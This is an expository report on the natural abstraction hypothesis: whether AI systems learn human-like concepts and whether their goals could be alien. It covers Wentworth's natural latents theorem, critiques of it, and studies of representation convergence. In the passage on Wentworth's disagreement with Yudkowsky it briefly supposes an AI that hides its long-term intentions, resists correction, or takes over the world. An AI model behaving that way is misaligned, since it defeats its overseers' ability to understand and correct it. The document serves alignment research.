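# Natural abstractions and how alien an AI's learned goals could be

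## What is being asked, and the two opposing answers

An AI system that pursues a goal must somehow represent what the goal is about. The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the structure of the world makes certain concepts, such as "tree" or "temperature", useful to almost any learner, so that learning systems of many kinds, including human brains, will end up with roughly the same ones. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, care about the hypothesis because training may produce a system with some other aim. If that system uses concepts similar to human ones, people could describe its aim, look for it inside the system and reason about what the system would do. If it does not, they might be unable to say what it is pursuing at all.

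A machine can only pursue a goal if its model of the world contains the concepts the goal is about. The paperclip maximizer, a machine in a stock thought experiment that converts everything within reach into paperclips, needs a concept of paperclips to count them or plan to make more. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts* (2024) treats this as the design problem of getting a model's ontology, the set of concepts in which it models the world, to include paperclips, or people. Human goals also depend on concepts. John Wentworth, the independent researcher who proposed the hypothesis, said in the AXRP podcast episode *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022) that he cares about his trousers, windows and trees and not much about fluctuations of quantum fields, although physics describes a tree as nothing but such fluctuations.

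### Two senses of "alien"

People call an imagined AI goal alien for two different reasons. The goal may be a bizarre preference about something familiar, such as wanting the universe full of paperclips. It may also concern something for which people have no concept. Daniel Filan, who conducted the AXRP interview, borrows an example from philosophy: the object composed of one random bit of Jupiter, one random bit of Mars and one random bit of a hat. A machine that modelled the world in such pieces could want more of something that people watching it couldn't identify. The natural abstraction hypothesis is only about this second kind of alienness, so it gives no reason to expect that an AI's preferences will be sane.

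An AI's goal may sound benign even if it is based on a concept humans don't share. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth imagines an AI whose goal is to keep "humans" around, but whose category of "humans" doesn't match ours. It would replace people with something else in that category that took fewer resources to maintain.

In this report, a goal is expressible if someone can state it briefly in human concepts, and accurately enough that the statement still holds in conditions unlike those of training. A goal is alien if no such statement exists. The paperclip goal is horrifying but expressible. An AI with an expressible goal could still be dangerous. In a discussion with readers of his 2021 post *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth said that an AI with an exact specification of "strawberry on a plate" would produce the strawberry, but would still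 be willing to take over the world and knock over some vases on the way.

### The hypothesis in three parts

*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* splits the hypothesis into three claims, which Wentworth calls abstractability, convergence and human-compatibility.

Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, whatever matters to distant things fits into a summary far smaller than the system itself. A gear consists of a huge number of atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only one number, the gear's angle of rotation. For a box of gas, the summary is the energy, the volume and the number of particles, because collisions scramble everything else. Let X be all the details of a system, Y anything far away from it, and f(X) the summary. The summary is good when P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)), which means that someone who has the summary learns nothing more about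 Y from the details. "Far away" can mean distant in space, later in time or many causal steps removed.

Convergence is the claim that learners with a wide variety of designs will find and use approximately the same summaries. Human-compatibility adds that these summaries are the concepts of everyday human thought and language. The claims can fail separately. The world might allow so many short summaries that no two learners find the same ones, or machines might agree with one another on concepts that people lack.

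How much the hypothesis claims depends on its wording. In 2021 Wentworth wrote that the summaries are "exactly" the concepts people typically use, while his slides at the Topos Institute make the claim only for "most human concepts". The weaker version is easier to believe, but the exceptions it allows could include the concepts in an AI's goal. A 2023 critique by other researchers, *Natural Abstractions*, separates the hypothesis from Wentworth's mathematical description of natural abstractions. Minds could converge even if that description is wrong. Wentworth conceded in 2022 that his theorems did not yet address which minds would converge. His later work on natural latents tries to narrow that gap with a formal account of when one learner's concepts must translate into another's.

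His standard example is a tree. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), he considers a model of a forest that tracks every molecule. The model predicts whatever the trees will do, and in that sense it fully contains them, but nothing in it marks which molecules make up a tree. Anyone who wanted to give a machine the goal "more trees" would still have to write the rule that picks out those molecules, which is the hard part. By contrast, researchers have found "tree" in neural networks trained only to predict, as the activity of one neuron or as a direction in the joint activity of a few.

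According to Wentworth, the molecular model doesn't need the concept of a tree because it keeps all the information all the time. A real network has to discard most of what it takes in. It can safely discard the exact position of each molecule in a trunk, because the random motion of the air between tree and observer hides any effect that position might have had, but what one tree has in common with distant trees is worth keeping. So the hypothesis concerns learners with limited memory and computation. It supports few predictions about a machine with so much of both that it had no need to summarise.

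In the AXRP interview, Wentworth gives another argument, based on how babies learn "apple" from one or two examples. There are so many possible rules for sorting one-megabyte images into apples and non-apples that, by his rough count, a learner with no head start would need about two to the power of a million examples. Babies must therefore be choosing from a short list of candidate concepts. That seems right, but the baby and the parent who names the apple have brains of the same design, so the short list might come from the brain and not from the world. Settling this requires evidence from learners unlike people.

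The usual examples also favor the hypothesis. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a forum post by someone working through the mathematics, criticizes the literature for repeatedly using gases, dogs, teacups and trees and very rarely discussing friendship, loyalty or goodness. One commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* expected the hypothesis to hold better for "tree" than for "justice", because what people mean by justice depends in part on social instincts that humans happened to evolve.

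### One right concept, or a small set of good ones

Even the concept of a tree varies between people. Stanford HAI's *When AI Imagines a Tree* describes how Nava Haghighi, a doctoral student in computer science, asked ChatGPT for a picture of a tree and got a trunk and branches without the roots she had in mind. Roots appeared only when her prompt began with the idea that everything in the world is connected. A comment on Wentworth's 2021 post gives a harder case. Traditional Polynesian navigators track the position of a third island, sometimes an imaginary one, against the stars, and Western anthropologists had great difficulty understanding what the navigators were talking about.

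Differences like these led one commenter to distinguish two versions of the hypothesis. In the unique version, each phenomenon has a single natural concept that every capable learner finds. In the useful version, there are a manageable number of good concepts, and different learners may pick different ones. The commenter accepted only the useful version but still hoped that an AI would learn enough concepts to include the human ones.

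Wentworth's reply is closer to the useful version than his original wording. He grants that needs and surroundings affect which concepts a mind learns. Islanders near the equator will have no concept of snow, and an alien that observes the Earth but cares about nothing on its surface will probably have no concept of trees. But he denies that concepts form a continuum. In his view, a mind either has the concept "tree" or lacks it, and no different concept is arbitrarily close to it. He compares this to algorithms that sort points into clusters. Given six clumps of points, one algorithm may report six clusters, another may report three columns, and a poor one may report a single blob. The exact boundaries will differ a little between algorithms, but none will report something halfway between six clusters and one. If he is right, an AI's goal concept (the internal concept its goal is about)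 might be one that people do not use but could learn, as the islanders could learn "snow".

Another commenter doubted that this holds once a summary is too big for the mind that needs it. The best way to compress a file without loss is the same whatever its owner values, but lossy compression discards information, and the best choice of what to discard depends on what the owner cares about. Any mind smaller than the world often has to use lossy compression. The objection is strongest for goals, because a machine with an odd goal has odd reasons for keeping some details and discarding others.

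### Item 33, and Wentworth's reading of it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. In item 33 of his list of reasons, *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (MIRI, 2022), he writes that an AI does not think in human concepts and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". He thinks that even what goes on inside GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, very likely would not translate well into human thinking.

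Yudkowsky offers little argument in item 33, and his claim in item 21 seems to be a reason to expect convergence. There he says that questions about what the environment is really like have something like a single answer, and that training pushes a system towards it because false predictions conflict with what the system observes. The tree example suggests how he could hold both views consistently. A molecule-by-molecule model and a forester's model can give the same predictions about a forest while sharing hardly any concepts. Two systems that agree about the facts will share concepts only if something else, such as the need to save memory, forces them to summarise those facts in the same way.

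In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth tries to trace most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky to this one point. By "delta" he means a small difference in belief that produces large differences elsewhere. His best guess is that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis. Wentworth expects most human concepts to translate into a strong AI's ontology, and gives Yudkowsky about a 10–20% chance of being right.

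Wentworth argues that if human concepts have no faithful counterpart inside the AI, its builders cannot give it human values. They also cannot rely on it to follow instructions, because the words do not mean to the AI what they mean to the builders. Nor can they make it corrigible, meaning disposed to accept correction and shutdown, unless corrigibility happens to be so natural a concept that even a very foreign mind has it. Researchers who try to read the AI's internals find loose correlations that break in new situations. The AI is clever enough to know all this and has a motive to hide its long-term intentions. In such a world, Wentworth finds a 99% probability of doom reasonable. If natural abstraction works, all of these technical approaches become possible again, though they may all still fail.

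Yudkowsky answered in the comments, more mildly than in item 33. He expected an AI's concepts to overlap somewhat with ours on the purely predictive side of nature, such as electrons, and to differ much more where a concept's boundaries depend on the workings of the mind that holds it. He also guessed that he and Wentworth disagreed more about whether machine learning can aim an AI at any target its builders choose, even when a fairly short translation of that target exists. Wentworth replied that he does not expect ordinary training to manage this either. They still disagree about how many human concepts translate and how long those translations are, which is a narrower dispute than item 33 suggests.

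### Why length matters

Wentworth's story of failure assumes, for simplicity, that translation is impossible, but he says it is more realistic to expect a translation that exists and is very long. In principle, a person can describe almost any physical thing by listing its particles and their positions, even Filan's scraps of Jupiter, Mars and a hat. If any description counted, every goal would be expressible and the question would be trivial.

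Long descriptions are hard to get right. Each yes-or-no choice added to a description doubles the number of possible descriptions of that length, so thirty choices allow about a billion and three hundred allow more than 10^90. The longer the description of a goal, the more evidence builders need to instil the right one in an AI, and the more researchers need to identify which one it has. Long descriptions also tend to fail in new situations. If researchers recorded what an AI pursued in each of ten thousand tests, the record would be accurate for those tests, but they couldn't use it to predict what the AI would pursue in the next one. The word "paperclip", by contrast, covers cases nobody has yet encountered.

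The direction of translation also matters. Wentworth is mostly concerned with translating human concepts into the AI's ontology, because he wants to give the AI a goal. Someone who wants to know what goal an AI already has needs to translate the AI's concepts into human ones. An AI that had every human concept and ten thousand more would satisfy Wentworth, but its goal could still be about one of the extra concepts.

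### The chain of claims

The argument that an AI's goals cannot be very alien therefore requires four claims to all be true. Someone who gave each claim an 80% chance and treated them as independent would give the whole argument about a 41% chance.

1. **Concepts converge.** Learners that differ in design, data and purpose arrive at the same summaries, or at least draw them from the same small set.
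2. **They converge on human concepts.** Agreement among machines is not enough if the shared concepts are ones that people lack.
3. **Goals attach to those concepts.** In *Alignment By Default* Wentworth gave roughly 70% to predictive systems forming a simple representation of human values, but only 10–20% to further training then aligning a system by way of it. Those low odds concern the intended target, and the limit on alien goals asks for less, since a system that misses human values and lands on paperclips has still landed on a human concept. The limit fails if training attaches the goal to some patchwork of features with no such concept behind it.
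4. **The concepts hold together in new conditions.** A concept may bundle several properties that always occurred together in training. Once they separate, a statement of the goal that used to be accurate no longer settles which of the properties the AI will pursue.

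## When one learner's concepts must translate into another's

As with the two models of a forest, learners can agree on every prediction and still explain the world with different concepts. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised this point about scientific theories. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) work out what further conditions guarantee that one learner's concepts can be translated into another's. The exact version of their theorem has a short proof, and its conditions help distinguish goals that people are sure to have concepts for from goals that they may lack concepts for.

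### Two learners with the same predictions

Two learners, Alice and Bob, both observe some data X, which divides into two parts, X1 and X2, such as the left and right halves of a photograph, or this week's weather and next week's. Each learner has a probabilistic model, and the two models give every possible X the same probability. X needn't cover everything the learners know, and they may disagree about the rest of the world.

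Alice's and Bob's models differ in their latent variables, which are quantities that a learner uses to explain its observations but doesn't observe directly. For example, a doctor may explain a fever and a rash by an infection, which is then a latent variable in the doctor's model. Alice wants to be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers. She can't look inside his model, so she wants this to hold whatever latent variable he uses.

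She can't have that assurance if Bob can use any model, because he might have no latent variables and just memorise a table of probabilities. Wentworth and Lorell therefore require that Bob's latent variable account for everything the two parts of the data have in common.

### Mediation and redundancy

This requirement is called mediation. A latent variable M mediates between X1 and X2 if the two parts are independent given M:

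P(X1, X2 | M) = P(X1 | M) × P(X2 | M)

In words, someone who knows M learns nothing more about X2 by looking at X1. With a loaded die, for example, the early rolls help a gambler predict the later ones only because they reveal how the die is loaded. Once the gambler knows the loading, the early rolls stop helping, so the loading mediates between the early and late rolls.

Redundancy is a condition on what the data reveal. A variable R is redundant over X1 and X2 if either part alone is enough to work it out, which means that there are functions f1 and f2 such that

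R = f1(X1) = f2(X2)

In a photograph of a bicycle, for example, the frame's colour is redundant over small patches of the frame, because any one patch shows it.

A mediator has to contain everything the parts share, but it can contain other information too, so a complete copy of X1 is a mediator. A redundant variable can contain only what both parts reveal, and it may contain almost nothing. A variable that is both a mediator and redundant is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell give the temperature of a gas as the standard example. Two well-separated chunks of gas at equilibrium have the same temperature, so either chunk reveals it, and someone who knows it learns nothing more about one chunk by examining the other.

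### Why a mediator fixes anything redundant

Suppose Alice's R is redundant and Bob's M mediates. Alice and Bob give X the same probabilities, so f1(X1) and f2(X2) always agree in Bob's model, just as they do in Alice's. R therefore has a definite value in both models.

X1 and X2 are independent given M, so their functions f1(X1) and f2(X2) are too. Both functions equal R, so R is independent of itself given M. For any value r, let p be the probability that R = r given M. By independence, the probability that f1(X1) = r and f2(X2) = r is p × p. Since both are R, that probability is also p. So p = p², which is true only if p is 0 or 1. Once M has a value, one value of R is certain and all the others are impossible, so R is a function of M.

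Suppose Bob's latent variable did not determine the bicycle's colour, leaving red and blue equally likely. The left half of the photograph would then show red or blue at random, the right half would do so independently, and the halves would disagree half the time. Since they never disagree, Bob's latent variable must already determine the colour.

Every mediator determines a natural latent, so the natural latent is the smallest mediator. A natural latent also determines every redundant variable, so it is the largest redundant variable. If Alice and Bob each have a natural latent over the same two parts, each latent therefore determines the other, and the two differ only in their labels, like a temperature given in Celsius and in Fahrenheit.

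No condition weaker than redundancy would give Alice her guarantee. Bob can use a copy of X1 as his latent variable, since it mediates between X1 and X2. If Alice's concept is a function of that copy, X1 alone must determine it. Bob could equally have used a copy of X2, so X2 alone must determine it as well. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that among latent variables that explain what the two parts share, only natural latents have this guarantee.

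This half of the result depends on a strange Bob, who memorises half of his data verbatim and uses it to explain the rest, which no brain does. A concept that fails the redundancy condition might still translate into every mind that people will ever deal with, although we couldn't prove that with this theorem.

### A coin flipped 1,000 times

Suppose we flip a coin 1,000 times without knowing its bias, meaning its probability of landing heads. Let X1 be the first 500 flips and X2 the last 500. Given the bias, the flips are independent, so the bias mediates exactly between X1 and X2. It is also close to redundant, because either half gives nearly the same estimate of it. If the coin is nearly fair, the fraction of heads in 500 flips typically misses the bias by about 0.022, the square root of 0.25/500.

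By contrast, neither half of the record is enough to tell whether flip 17 matches flip 803. Flip 17 is in the first half and flip 803 is in the second, so someone who has seen only one half knows how one of the two flips landed, but with a nearly fair coin the odds of a match are still about even. Knowing the coin's bias doesn't help either, so a learner who summarised the whole record by its bias would have lost this fact.

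Yet "flip 17 matches flip 803" is a short sentence that any English speaker understands, and anyone who kept a record of the flips could check it. A concept that fails the conditions is not guaranteed to translate, but people may still be able to state it clearly.

### When the conditions hold only approximately

Exact natural latents are rare in messy data. If every value of X1 can occur with every value of X2, however improbably, then f1(X1) = f2(X2) must hold for every combination, which is possible only if R is constant. For example, almost any coin could land heads 500 times and then tails 500 times, so nothing informative about the coin is exactly redundant. The theorem would therefore be of little use without an approximate version.

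Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. The redundancy error, ε_red, is a limit on how much uncertainty about R remains after someone has seen just one of the parts. The mediation error, ε_med, limits how much the two parts still reveal about each other given M. With H(R | M) for the uncertainty about R that remains given M, the theorem becomes

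H(R | M) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

The reasoning resembles the exact proof. For someone who already knows M, reading X1 removes all but ε_red bits of the uncertainty about R, so X1 must carry at least H(R | M) − ε_red bits about R. But X2 also fixes R to within ε_red, so X1 can carry at most ε_red more bits about R than it carries about X2. Given M, X1 carries at most ε_med bits about X2, and therefore at most ε_med + ε_red bits about R. Combining the two limits gives the bound.

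The worked example uses two batches of 1,000 coin flips and treats every bias as equally likely at the start. R is whether heads or tails were in the majority in the first batch. The bias mediates exactly, so ε_med is zero. The second batch nearly always has the same majority as the first, and leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about R. Most of that uncertainty comes from coins within about 0.03 of fair, which make up about 6% of the possibilities. The theorem then implies that the bias determines R to within about 0.12 bits. Because the first batch determines R exactly, a more careful count halves this to 0.058 bits.

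The bias is a harder case than the majority. No number of flips reveals it to every decimal place, so a redundant version has to be rounded. With rounding to the nearest tenth, two halves of 500 flips each will give different answers about 20% of the time, averaged over coins of every possible bias. Rounding to "mostly heads" or "mostly tails" makes the halves agree almost always, but that summary no longer mediates, because a first half with 90% heads still predicts a second half with about 90% heads, which "mostly heads" doesn't account for. The unrounded bias mediates exactly, but the second half adds about half a bit to what the first half revealed about it, because doubling the number of flips shrinks the uncertainty by a factor of √2. The bias is therefore a reasonable approximation to a natural latent, but the error isn't negligible, since the two halves share only about 3.4 bits of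 information in total.

In earlier work, the same two researchers used a looser kind of redundancy, under which the parts must give about the same information about a latent variable but need not determine its value. They announced a proof that whenever such a latent variable exists, so does one whose value the parts do determine. They later found a fatal flaw in the proof and left the problem open. The problem matters to the theory because most everyday inferences are loose in this way. For example, someone who meets two members of a family may form similar impressions of the family's wealth from each, but neither meeting determines how wealthy the family is.

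The size of the error also depends on how a learner divides the data. Wentworth and Lorell note that their bound gets worse as the number of parts grows. Treating 1,000 rolls of a loaded die as 1,000 separate parts gives a poor bound, while dividing them into two batches of 500 gives a much better one.

### What the theorem implies for an AI's goals

The guarantee covers translation in only one direction, from the redundant concept to the mediator. To give an AI the goal "more trees", people need "tree" to be redundant in the data, and they need the AI's model to mediate. To learn what goal an AI already has, they need the AI's goal concept to be redundant and human concepts to mediate.

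An AI's model may mediate where human concepts don't, so a guarantee that concepts translate in one direction doesn't guarantee that they translate in the other. Scientific theories show the same asymmetry. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that if an old theory's concepts are natural latents, they are sure to carry over to any new theory that explains the same observations, as Newtonian gravity carries over to general relativity as a special case. This doesn't mean that a physicist who knew only the old theory could have stated the new one's concepts.

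So an AI's goal concept is sure to be a function of human concepts if three things hold for some pair of parts of the data:

- The AI and people make the same predictions about those parts.
- Either part alone reveals the goal concept.
- Human concepts account for everything the two parts share.

The goal concept doesn't also have to mediate. An AI might want a factory to make more paperclips, for example. The factory's output shows up in both its steel purchases and its shipping records, and people already explain why the two match by the number of paperclips the factory made. Whatever internal variable the AI uses for the output, people have a concept that determines that variable's value, at least approximately.

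Now suppose the goal concept isn't redundant. A goal of making flip 17 match flip 803 would be odd but easy to state. A goal of getting an even number of heads among some arbitrary subset of the 1,000 flips is harder to state, because it has to specify whether each flip belongs to the subset. That takes 1,000 yes-or-no choices, and most subsets have no description much shorter than that. Neither half of the record is enough to tell whether the number is even, and knowing the bias doesn't help. This goal is alien because it has no short statement. Filan's object made of scraps of Jupiter, Mars and a hat is similar, since none of the scraps indicates what the others are. The theorem can't rule out such goals. The reason to doubt that an AI would have one is the earlier argument that a learner with limited memory won't keep track of such a quantity unless training rewards it for doing so.

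If human concepts fail to mediate, the AI's goal may involve something ordinary that people haven't thought of. Suppose illness in two towns rises and falls together because both draw water from a polluted river. People have noticed the pattern and can predict it, but they don't know the cause. An AI trained on the clinics' records infers a hidden quantity that rises and falls with illness in both towns. That quantity is redundant because either town's records reveal it, but no human concept determines its value. People could probably learn the concept, since they have access to the same records, but the theorem doesn't show how hard that would be.

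If people hadn't even noticed the pattern, they and the AI would make different predictions about the two towns, and the theorem wouldn't apply. It often won't apply to an AI that predicts much better than people do. But the learners need to agree only about the parts in question, so an AI with far better physics than ours might still agree with us about where the paperclips are.

The approximate version is also less reliable for goals than for predictions, because its error terms are averages over the data that both learners expect to see. In the coin example, nearly all of the 0.058 bits came from the small fraction of coins that were almost fair, and for those coins the bias barely indicates the majority. A translation that fails in 6% of cases can be good enough for someone who only wants to predict. But a machine that pursues a goal can change which cases occur, and it might make the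 rare ones common.

### Objections to the theory

Much of the criticism of the natural abstraction hypothesis predates the 2025 theorem. In 2023, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner critiqued Wentworth's earlier results, and some of their objections no longer apply.

One criticism of Wentworth's theorems was that they concerned infinite limits. His "telephone theorem" identifies what information survives in the limit as it passes along an endless chain of variables, like a message in the game of telephone. But a gear's rotation matters to someone standing a few feet away and makes no difference in another galaxy, so it wouldn't count as an abstraction in the infinite limit. Wentworth agreed, and later said that the finite case had turned out to be harder than he expected. The 2025 theorem needs only two parts of finite size, and it has explicit error terms.

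Nate Soares of MIRI shares the hope behind Wentworth's research but raised a similar problem in his review of it. He imagines trying to predict one particle's velocity in a box of gas after a long time. Anyone who can't track the whole gas almost perfectly can do no better than use the average energy per particle, so even a superintelligence would need something equivalent to the concept of energy. Soares wanted to know whether "window" is at all like "energy" in this respect. Wentworth offered him a theorem, but it applied only to infinitely many variables, and Soares pointed out that the number of windows is finite.

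Soares's deeper objection still stands. Another of Wentworth's results assumed that a short summary of the data exists and derived the form of the probabilities from that. Soares replied that the existence of short summaries was what he wanted explained, and Wentworth conceded that this was a great big gap. The 2025 theorem doesn't fill it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that a natural latent doesn't always exist, and they have no general result on how often one exists in the real world. A natural latent also doesn't have to be short. If X1 and X2 are identical copies of a photograph, their natural latent is the entire photograph.

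Chan, Lang and Jenner also objected that the results depend on how someone divides the world into variables. For example, if two particles on a line are always on the same side of a zero mark, either particle's position reveals the side, so that information is redundant. But a physicist might equally well describe the pair by their midpoint and the distance between them. Then only the midpoint reveals the side, so the information is no longer redundant.

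Wentworth answered that the world strongly favours some divisions over others. Physical influences travel from place to place, and a machine's sensors measure particular patches of space and time, not mixtures of five distant patches. One of the critics doubted that this was enough, because the midpoint is a reasonable quantity even though it combines distant things, and a long series of small local changes of description can add up to a large one. A physicist said that attempts to define the branches of a quantum wavefunction run into a similar problem, and that several researchers working on it also rely on locality to solve it.

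Wentworth and Lorell assume that the learners can agree on some division into parts. That seems safe for a robot that sees the same room as its owner, but less obviously safe for a system that receives sound as a list of frequencies, because each frequency is calculated from the whole recording. Such a system might find redundancy between parts that people wouldn't think of as parts.

The objection that bears most directly on goals is about encoding. Saying that M fixes R means only that a function from M to R exists, and that function might be impossible to use. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of a one-way permutation, a scrambling rule that is easy to apply and practically impossible to undo. Suppose Bob's latent variable is a copy of the first 500 flips, scrambled by such a rule. It contains all the information in the original, so it mediates, and by the theorem it approximately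 fixes whether heads were in the majority over the whole record. But nobody could work out the majority from it. Wentworth said he totally agreed with this criticism and encoding had become his main line of work.

The 2025 theorem is still about whether a function exists, and it doesn't limit the function's length or the time needed to compute it. A goal is expressible only if it can be stated briefly, so the theorem alone can't prove that any goal is expressible. The proof would also need the premise that brains and trained networks store their concepts in forms that are easy to read and translate, and only measurements of real networks can support that premise.

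One reviewer of the critique added that a theory about what all minds learn should cover learning itself, including how many examples and how much computation it takes to acquire a concept. The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob already have finished models that make identical predictions. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that learners will tend to find natural latents. A learner that must pass its predictions through a narrow internal channel should favour the smallest mediator, and a learner that can't rely on any single input should favour information available from many inputs. Both tendencies are plausible, but no theorem yet shows that training produces them.

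Some readers doubted that everyday concepts meet the conditions. One pointed out that two children resemble each other in many ways that "human" doesn't account for. For the concept to make individual people independent of one another, it would have to include the details of every subgroup such as children, and nobody means that much by the word. Another reader asked about the number three. There may be three things on the floor of a room, a rug, a sweater and a bottle of water, but you can't tell from any one of them how many there are.

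The first of these doubts matters little to whether people can state an AI's goal. "Human" doesn't have to mediate alone, because people can use it together with "child", "woman" and all their other concepts. The example of three matters more. People have the concept although it fails the redundancy condition here, so the theorem must leave out some of the concepts that different minds share.

Soares guessed that any definition loose enough to count windows as a natural abstraction would count an enormous number of other things too, and that which ones a mind pays attention to would depend heavily on its design, training and objectives. None of the later mathematics contradicts this. The theorem applies to one pair of parts at a time, and the world has a vast number of pairs, so an AI's goal might concern a natural latent over two parts that no person has thought to compare.

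### Condensation, a different route to convergence

Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) starts from a learner's need to answer questions. According to *Elementary Condensation*, the paper claims roughly that there is a right answer about which concepts a body of data contains, and that any two learners who divide up the data well enough will agree on it. This contradicts a common suspicion, described in *A Summary of Condensation*, that how a model breaks down into concepts is arbitrary and depends on the learner's starting assumptions and on implementation details.

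Abram Demski's review, *Condensation*, introduces condensation by contrasting it with Claude Shannon's theory of information, in which everything has to be encoded. Eisenstat's learner has to answer only some questions, and the fewer stored bits it has to look up for each one, the better. According to *Condensation and Relevance*, ordinary compression mixes all the information together, while condensation sorts it into separate pieces, so that a typical question requires only a few of them.

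A small example shows why this favours particular concepts. Suppose that two questions each have a two-bit answer, that one of the bits is common to both answers, and that the remaining bits are unrelated. A learner could store the information in several ways:

| Way of storing the information | Bits read for one answer | Bits read for both answers |
|---|---|---|
| One book with everything in it | 3 | 3 |
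| A separate book for each answer | 2 | 4 |
| One book for the common bit, and one for each remaining bit | 2 | 3 |

No arrangement can do better than the last one, because Shannon's theory sets a minimum of two bits for one answer and three for both. To reach that minimum, a learner has to separate the common bit from the rest. The common bit is also a natural latent over the two answers, since either answer reveals it and the answers are independent given its value. In this simple case, the two theories pick out the same concept.

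Natural latents and condensation differ when some parts of the data share something that other parts don't. A reader of an earlier post on natural latents described three boxes of doughnuts. All three have the same proportion of large doughnuts, but only the first two have the same proportion of chocolate ones. Given enough doughnuts from each box, any one box reveals the proportion of large ones. But that proportion doesn't mediate between the boxes, because the first two also share their proportion of chocolate doughnuts. Adding the chocolate proportion to the latent wouldn't help, because the third box doesn't reveal it. So the three boxes have no natural latent, and someone using Wentworth and Lorell's theorem would have to think to consider size alone or compare only the first two boxes. Under condensation, the learner would keep one book for all three boxes and another for the first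 two, without anyone choosing in advance which boxes to compare.

In return, condensation requires more of the learners. Bob's latent variable in the 2025 theorem can contain any amount of useless material as long as it mediates. Eisenstat's learners must organise their knowledge nearly as well as possible, which a trained network might not do, and they must be answering the same questions. If an AI is trained to answer questions that people never ask, its best set of books may differ from the human one even when both are perfectly organised.

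## How far trained networks converge, with each other and with people

The theorem about natural latents applies to finished models that meet its conditions, but it doesn't show whether training produces such models. To find out, researchers give two trained networks the same inputs and check whether both treat the same ones as similar.

### Two measures of similarity, and how they can disagree

Each layer of a network turns an input into a list of numbers, which we can picture as the coordinates of a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Two networks can hold the same information along different axes, much as two maps of a city can have different directions at the top, so researchers compare the relations between points rather than the coordinates themselves.

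One measure counts shared nearest neighbours. For each input i, let N_A(i) be the k inputs closest to it in network A, and N_B(i) the k closest in network B. The score is the average over all n inputs of

|N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

A score of 1 means that every input has the same k neighbours in both networks. Two unrelated networks would score about k/(n − 1) by chance, or about 0.01 for 10 neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

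Centered kernel alignment (CKA) also takes account of how similar the inputs are. First, shift the points so that their average is zero. Then, for each pair of inputs i and j, multiply their coordinates together one by one and add up the results, which gives a table of similarities K(i, j) for each network. The CKA of the two networks is

Σ K_A(i, j) K_B(i, j) / √(Σ K_A(i, j)² × Σ K_B(i, j)²)

where each sum runs over all pairs. It is 1 if one table is a scaled copy of the other. The largest entries count the most, so CKA mainly reflects the broad layout of the points.

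Suppose that three networks place eight words on a line, at these positions:

| Network | cat | dog | oak | pine | car | bus | piano | violin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
| B | 10 | 11 | 110 | 111 | 0 | 1 | 100 | 101 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 100 | 110 | 101 | 111 |

For points on a line, CKA is the square of the correlation between the two lists of positions. Every word has the same nearest neighbour in A as in B, so the neighbour score for k = 1 is 1. But the pairs are in different places, so the CKA is nearly 0. In both A and C, the living things are far from the manufactured ones, which gives a CKA of 0.98, although no word has the same nearest neighbour in both.

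The measures can also give different results when two networks rank all the distances in the same order. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plato to Aristotle* that stretching the distances unevenly, without changing their order, keeps every neighbour the same but can still lower CKA.

Neither measure detects concepts directly. Two networks might both put "cat" near "dog", one because the animals have similar shapes and the other because people write about them in similar ways. We would expect high scores if the networks had the same concepts, but high scores don't prove that they do.

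### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Photographs and sentences are like two sets of shadows cast by the same world, so networks that model either well enough should end up with similar representations of that world.

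"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a wide range of tasks represented images in similar ways, while the weak ones varied more. It then compared vision models with language models trained only on text, giving the vision models images from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. It measured similarity by counting how often two models placed the same items close together. The better a language model predicted text, the more its nearest neighbours overlapped with those of the vision models.

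Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so broader training leaves fewer options. Larger networks can represent more functions, which makes them more likely to reach the best solution if there is one. Deep networks also tend to favour simple solutions, and larger ones do so more strongly, which narrows the options further. All three causes would support the natural abstraction hypothesis, since none depends on what a particular learner is for. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that convergence is limited because different senses carry different information. Touch, for example, can reveal an object's shape but not its colour.

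The agreement was modest. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison for the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA and found a score of 0.135, meaning that the two models typically shared one or two neighbours out of ten. That is about 14 times what chance would give, but far from a common representation. The case for convergence therefore depends mostly on the trend towards more agreement as models improve, and on whether that trend continues.

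### Correcting for chance

Larger networks may look more alike because of how researchers measure similarity. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two problems. When a network has many dimensions and researchers test it on few inputs, the similarity measure CKA is well above zero even for unrelated networks. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, so the best match is more likely to be high by chance.

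They correct for this by shuffling the captions so that each image has a random partner, then repeating the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. Doing this many times shows how high the score can go by chance. The corrected score counts only the amount above a threshold that shuffled pairs would exceed about 5% of the time.

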